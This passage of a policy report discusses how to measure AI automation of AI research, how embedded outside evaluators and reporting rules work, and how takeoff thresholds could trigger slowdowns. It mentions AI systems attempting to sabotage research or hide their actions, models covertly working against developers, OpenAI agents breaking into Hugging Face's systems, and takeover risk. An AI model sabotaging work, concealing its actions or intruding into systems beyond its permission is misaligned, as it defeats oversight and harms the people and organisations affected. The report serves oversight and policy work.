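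The uplift method shows how much room there is for this. Kokotajlo estimated that AI makes programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months. If the present speed-up were 1.2 times, reaching full automation would take about 33 months. He based the five-month doubling time partly on Anthropic's staff surveys and partly on the opinions of Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who also reviewed Forethought's paper.

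Because the forecasts share assumptions, one new result could also change several of them at once. If a trial showed that AI research slows sharply when experimental compute is scarce, Forethought would have to lower its estimate of *r*, Chan and colleagues' tenfold acceleration might disappear, and the AI Futures Project would have to expect smaller gains from better research taste.

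## How governments and companies could gather the evidence and act on it

A few AI companies hold most of the data that could change these forecasts. Before the data can affect policy, somebody has to record the right quantities, outsiders have to see them, and decision-makers have to agree in advance how they will respond. By November 2026, companies were publishing some measurements of their own research and had begun to give outsiders access. They had said much less about which results would make them slow down.

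### What companies could measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking that automation. It argues that existing data, mostly benchmark scores, doesn't show whether automation speeds up safety research as much as other research, or whether people can still check the work. Alan Chan also led the September paper with Hinton and Bengio.

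Several of the metrics are directly relevant to takeoff speed. A company could report how much less compute it needs each year to reach a given score, how it divides its chips between different kinds of research, and what share of its research budget it spends on compute. It could also install software that records how researchers spend their day. If they moved from writing code to directing and checking AI, that would be stronger evidence of automation than a benchmark score.

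Other metrics concern the oversight gap, the paper's term for the difference between how much checking the research needs and how much it gets. A company could record which major decisions, such as launching a training run, relied on AI. It could also count the faults in AI-written work and the times an AI system tried to sabotage research or hide what it had done. If AI's role in major decisions grew, that would be more worrying if faults were rising too.

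Any one of these figures can mislead. A shrinking research staff might be a sign of automation, but hiring could also continue until very late in the process, because people can become more valuable just before full automation by doing the parts that AI can't.

Cunningham and colleagues ask for the figures that would fill the biggest gaps in their model. They want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside companies, how those companies divide their research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

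To estimate efficiency growth, researchers need the training compute of models released since 2024, including post-training, and results from training runs of several sizes. OpenAI made a start in November by releasing data on its models' perplexity over time, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) called an excellent sign in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. It can fall because of better algorithms or a larger training run, so researchers also need the compute figures.

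A total for research spending isn't enough either, because computing gets cheaper while salaries don't. Suppose a company's algorithmic efficiency and its research spending both triple in a year. If prices stay the same, research effort has tripled too, and *r* is 1. If the average price of research inputs halves, the money buys six times as much research effort as before, and *r* is about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues therefore want companies to publish their own price index alongside the total.

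They also suggest a cheap substitute for trials with randomised compute budgets. A company could ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. But the answers, like trials that only double compute, would reveal little about a distant ceiling. In the CES formula with equal weights, doubling the staff alone raises the pace by 41 percent if ρ is 0 and by 38 percent if ρ is −0.4, and nobody can guess precisely enough to tell the two apart.

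The table shows which questions the main figures would help to settle. The reasons for resistance are based partly on Chan, Padarath and colleagues' ratings of how sensitive each figure would be.

| Figure | What it would help to settle | Why a company may resist |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of recent models | How fast algorithms improve, and so *r* | Rivals could learn its methods and plans |
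| Research spending by input | Whether chips or people limit progress | It reveals priorities |
| Share of advances made by AI | How much each generation of AI adds to research | A high share could alarm the public, and a low one could undercut marketing |
| How researchers spend their time | Which work AI has really taken over | Staff privacy |
| AI's part in major decisions | Whether people still direct the research | It exposes internal strategy |
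| Faults and attempted sabotage | Whether checking keeps up with the work | Customers may lose confidence, and attackers may learn of weaknesses |

Governments could get around some of this resistance by collecting the figures confidentially and publishing only industry totals, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest. But those totals could hide the most important fact about takeoff, that one company has sped up sharply. If one of five equally large companies began making progress five times as fast and the other four didn't change, the average would rise by only 80 percent. Officials would therefore need to see each company's figures, even if the public saw only the totals.

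### Outside evaluators

The September paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls on governments to make companies report how much they have automated, how fast they are progressing, how they divide research spending and how they use AI in major research decisions. It also proposes embedding auditors in the companies. According to Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, it calls for mandatory reporting of incidents as well. Two of its authors, Pachocki and Clark, work for companies that would have to comply, although Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that all the authors wrote in a personal capacity.

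Until recently, outside testers often saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is using the model internally. During internal testing in the summer of 2026, for instance, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Evidence of a takeoff would also appear inside a company first.

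In September, Dario Amodei promised to admit independent evaluators to Anthropic, and Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI, saying they would have "employee-like access". Anthropic reported on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give METR such access. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. METR's November estimate of the pace at Anthropic, though heavily redacted, suggests how much outsiders can learn from internal data and conversations with staff.

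OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four groups.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the quality of its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run |
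| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

None of these assessments is designed to measure how fast OpenAI's research is going. They may well make its models safer, but they won't show whether the acceleration METR found at Anthropic is happening at OpenAI too.

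Critics also say the access is much narrower than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

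The publishing terms are just as important. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain its own limits as essential to the agreement. The right at least lets readers tell the questions Apollo answered from those it couldn't investigate.

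Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control in early October. Anthropic said this did not describe all its talks. It said evaluators it already knew could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek the right to approve whole reports.

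The companies also discussed barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time. That might protect trade secrets, but it would make it harder to compare companies' progress by the same method. Evaluators could use such comparisons to tell whether the whole industry is accelerating or a single company is catching up.

Employees may also be afraid to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. CNBC also raises the question of who will pay the evaluators, most of which are small non-profits.

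### What the law already covers

A company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement just when its results become worrying. Some existing rules cover AI that a company uses only internally. California's frontier AI law, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use of their models, and to send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use. But the law doesn't require them to report how fast their research is going. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market, so a model that a company kept entirely for its own research might fall outside the act.

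California has also sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can reveal internal documents, but probably too slowly to help during a takeoff.

### Which results would trigger action

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed levels at which its automation metrics would trigger limits. Anthropic hasn't said, for example, what it would do if Claude led 50 or 90 percent of its AI research.

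In 2024, a group of international scientists proposed a simpler trigger. They said no AI system should be able to improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Mindermann, McGurk and colleagues (2025) note that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. An engineer who approved a hundred AI-written changes in an afternoon without reading them would technically satisfy the rule.

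The companies' safety frameworks contain thresholds for AI research, but the thresholds measure different things. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind entries below come from the 2025 versions, and companies revise these documents often.

| Framework | Threshold for AI research |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress reaches, or the company expects it to reach, twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause |
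| OpenAI, lower threshold | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, higher threshold | AI becomes a superhuman research scientist, or a generation's improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI speeds up AI development substantially beyond historical rates |
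| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can replace any Google team working to improve AI, at a similar cost |

If AI tripled a company's rate of progress while people still did essential parts of the research, the company would pass Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's higher one. Whether it passed Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold would depend on what "substantially" means. A regulator could not easily compare the companies' declarations unless they adopted a common definition.

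### How much happens before anyone is sure

A threshold based on pace can confirm an acceleration only after it has lasted for a while. Suppose a company's models normally gain 15 points a year on a capability index, and the pace suddenly doubles to 30. Each score has a typical error of two points (an invented figure). The company compares its scores at the start and end of a waiting period and declares a doubling if the gain is closer to 30 points a year than to 15.

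The table shows how often it would be wrong and how much progress its models would make during the wait, measured in months or years at the old pace. In the last column, the pace starts at twice the old one and then doubles every three months.

| Waiting period | Chance of a false alarm, or of missing a real doubling | Progress if the pace stays doubled | Progress if the pace keeps doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
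| 3 months | 25 percent | 6 months | 9 months |
| 6 months | 9 percent | 1 year | 2.2 years |
| 12 months | less than 1 percent | 2 years | 11 years |

If the pace stays at double the old one, a six-month wait allows six extra months of progress, which institutions could probably handle. But if the pace keeps doubling, it will already be eight times the old pace by the time the company is reasonably sure. OpenAI's higher threshold carries a similar risk, because four months at five times the old pace would bring 20 months of progress.

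The delay has been longer in practice. METR published its estimate for Anthropic about a year after the faster period began. If the pace was double throughout that year, Anthropic's models had by then made about as much progress as they would have made in two years at the old rate.

A company can reduce the delay by responding to the size of a gain instead of always waiting for a fixed period. In the last column of the table, scores would rise by about 11 points in the first three months, compared with a normal rise of fewer than four. Measurement error would produce a gain that large less than 1 percent of the time, so waiting another three months would add little certainty. A slower change takes longer to confirm, but it also gives the company more time to do so. Anthropic's threshold also allows for early action because it counts progress that the company expects, but that relies on the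 judgement of people who may have strong reasons to keep going.

### False alarms and missed ones

Acting early means accepting more false alarms. If there is a 10 percent chance that the pace has doubled, an alarm after three months would be wrong about three times out of four, and an alarm after six months would be wrong about half the time. A temporary jump from a single discovery could cause additional false alarms, even with perfect measurements.

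A needless pause delays useful products and medical research, and could let a less careful competitor take the lead. After two or three needless pauses, officials might ignore the next alarm. Missing a real acceleration could do far more harm, because AI might become too powerful to control before anyone intervened. In the example, pausing after a three-month alarm is worthwhile if missing a real doubling would do more than three times as much harm as a needless pause. Someone who fears extinction will easily accept that it would, but someone who thinks a doubled pace would soon run into bottlenecks may not.

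After three months of apparent doubling, a company could start with steps less drastic than a pause. It could test its models more often, let auditors examine the causes and require more human review of AI-written research, and halt training only if stronger evidence emerged. Because the first steps disrupt little, they would be worth taking even if many alarms turned out to be false. They would also produce some of the evidence needed to justify more disruptive ones.

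### Whether to limit the pace of development

According to the news agency ANI, Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for evaluators inside companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The September paper goes further and suggests a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities. It also recommends that companies do AI research in secure, isolated environments, and that somebody have the power to shut down high-stakes experiments. Ord lists similar options, including a monthly cap on capability gains, compulsory pauses at set capability levels, and bans on certain approaches to self-improvement.

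Paul Christiano, who long defended the soft-takeoff view, now also favours slowing down. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says AI capabilities will probably improve much faster within a year or two as AI automates AI research. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks companies should probably slow down now, until they have the security and risk management to stop later, when it matters most. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking only for himself.

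The Trump administration prefers to let companies set the pace of AI development. In late September, President Trump presented a voluntary accord that encourages them to work with outside auditors, and he praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", CNBC reports. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, noting that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. That shows a company can slow down by itself, but not that it would do so in a close race, when it might lose the lead by waiting a month.

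Another objection is that progress will slow even if nobody limits it. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes an imaginary company where 800 of 1,000 researchers look for small gains in efficiency. If they were already finding most of the practical ones, adding a vast number of AI researchers might raise the yearly gain by only a fifth. The essay presents this as one possibility among several and favours targeted policy whatever happens. It also warns that the public might not notice even a dramatic acceleration, because AI already improves faster than most people can follow.

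If bottlenecks are as strong as sceptics expect, a limit on the pace of AI progress set well above the present rate would cost companies little. If a company were forbidden to improve its models at more than three times the present rate, for example, it would never reach the limit and would pay only to measure its progress. The sceptics' case is therefore stronger against an immediate slowdown than against a limit that takes effect only if progress accelerates sharply.

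Enforcement may be the harder problem. In the example above, a model normally gains 1.25 points a month, less than the error in a single score, so nobody could reliably enforce a monthly cap. A limit on chips would be easier to check, but it wouldn't prevent a software intelligence explosion. Restricting how much AI research a company's newest models may do would target the feedback loop more directly. Inspectors would need access to the company's internal records to check such a rule, so the disputes over evaluators' access matter for any future limit.

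A company that slowed down alone might also fall behind. The September paper therefore recommends international agreements to control the pace of progress if necessary. It also recommends developing the tools to verify them ahead of time. RAND similarly argues for preparing before it is clear how fast takeoff will be. According to Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 473*, RAND advises the United States to spend money now to keep its options open. This includes paying for better ways to see what the most advanced AI systems can do at home and abroad, technology to verify agreements, officials with the expertise to regulate AI, and plans for an emergency. Most of these would take years to develop.
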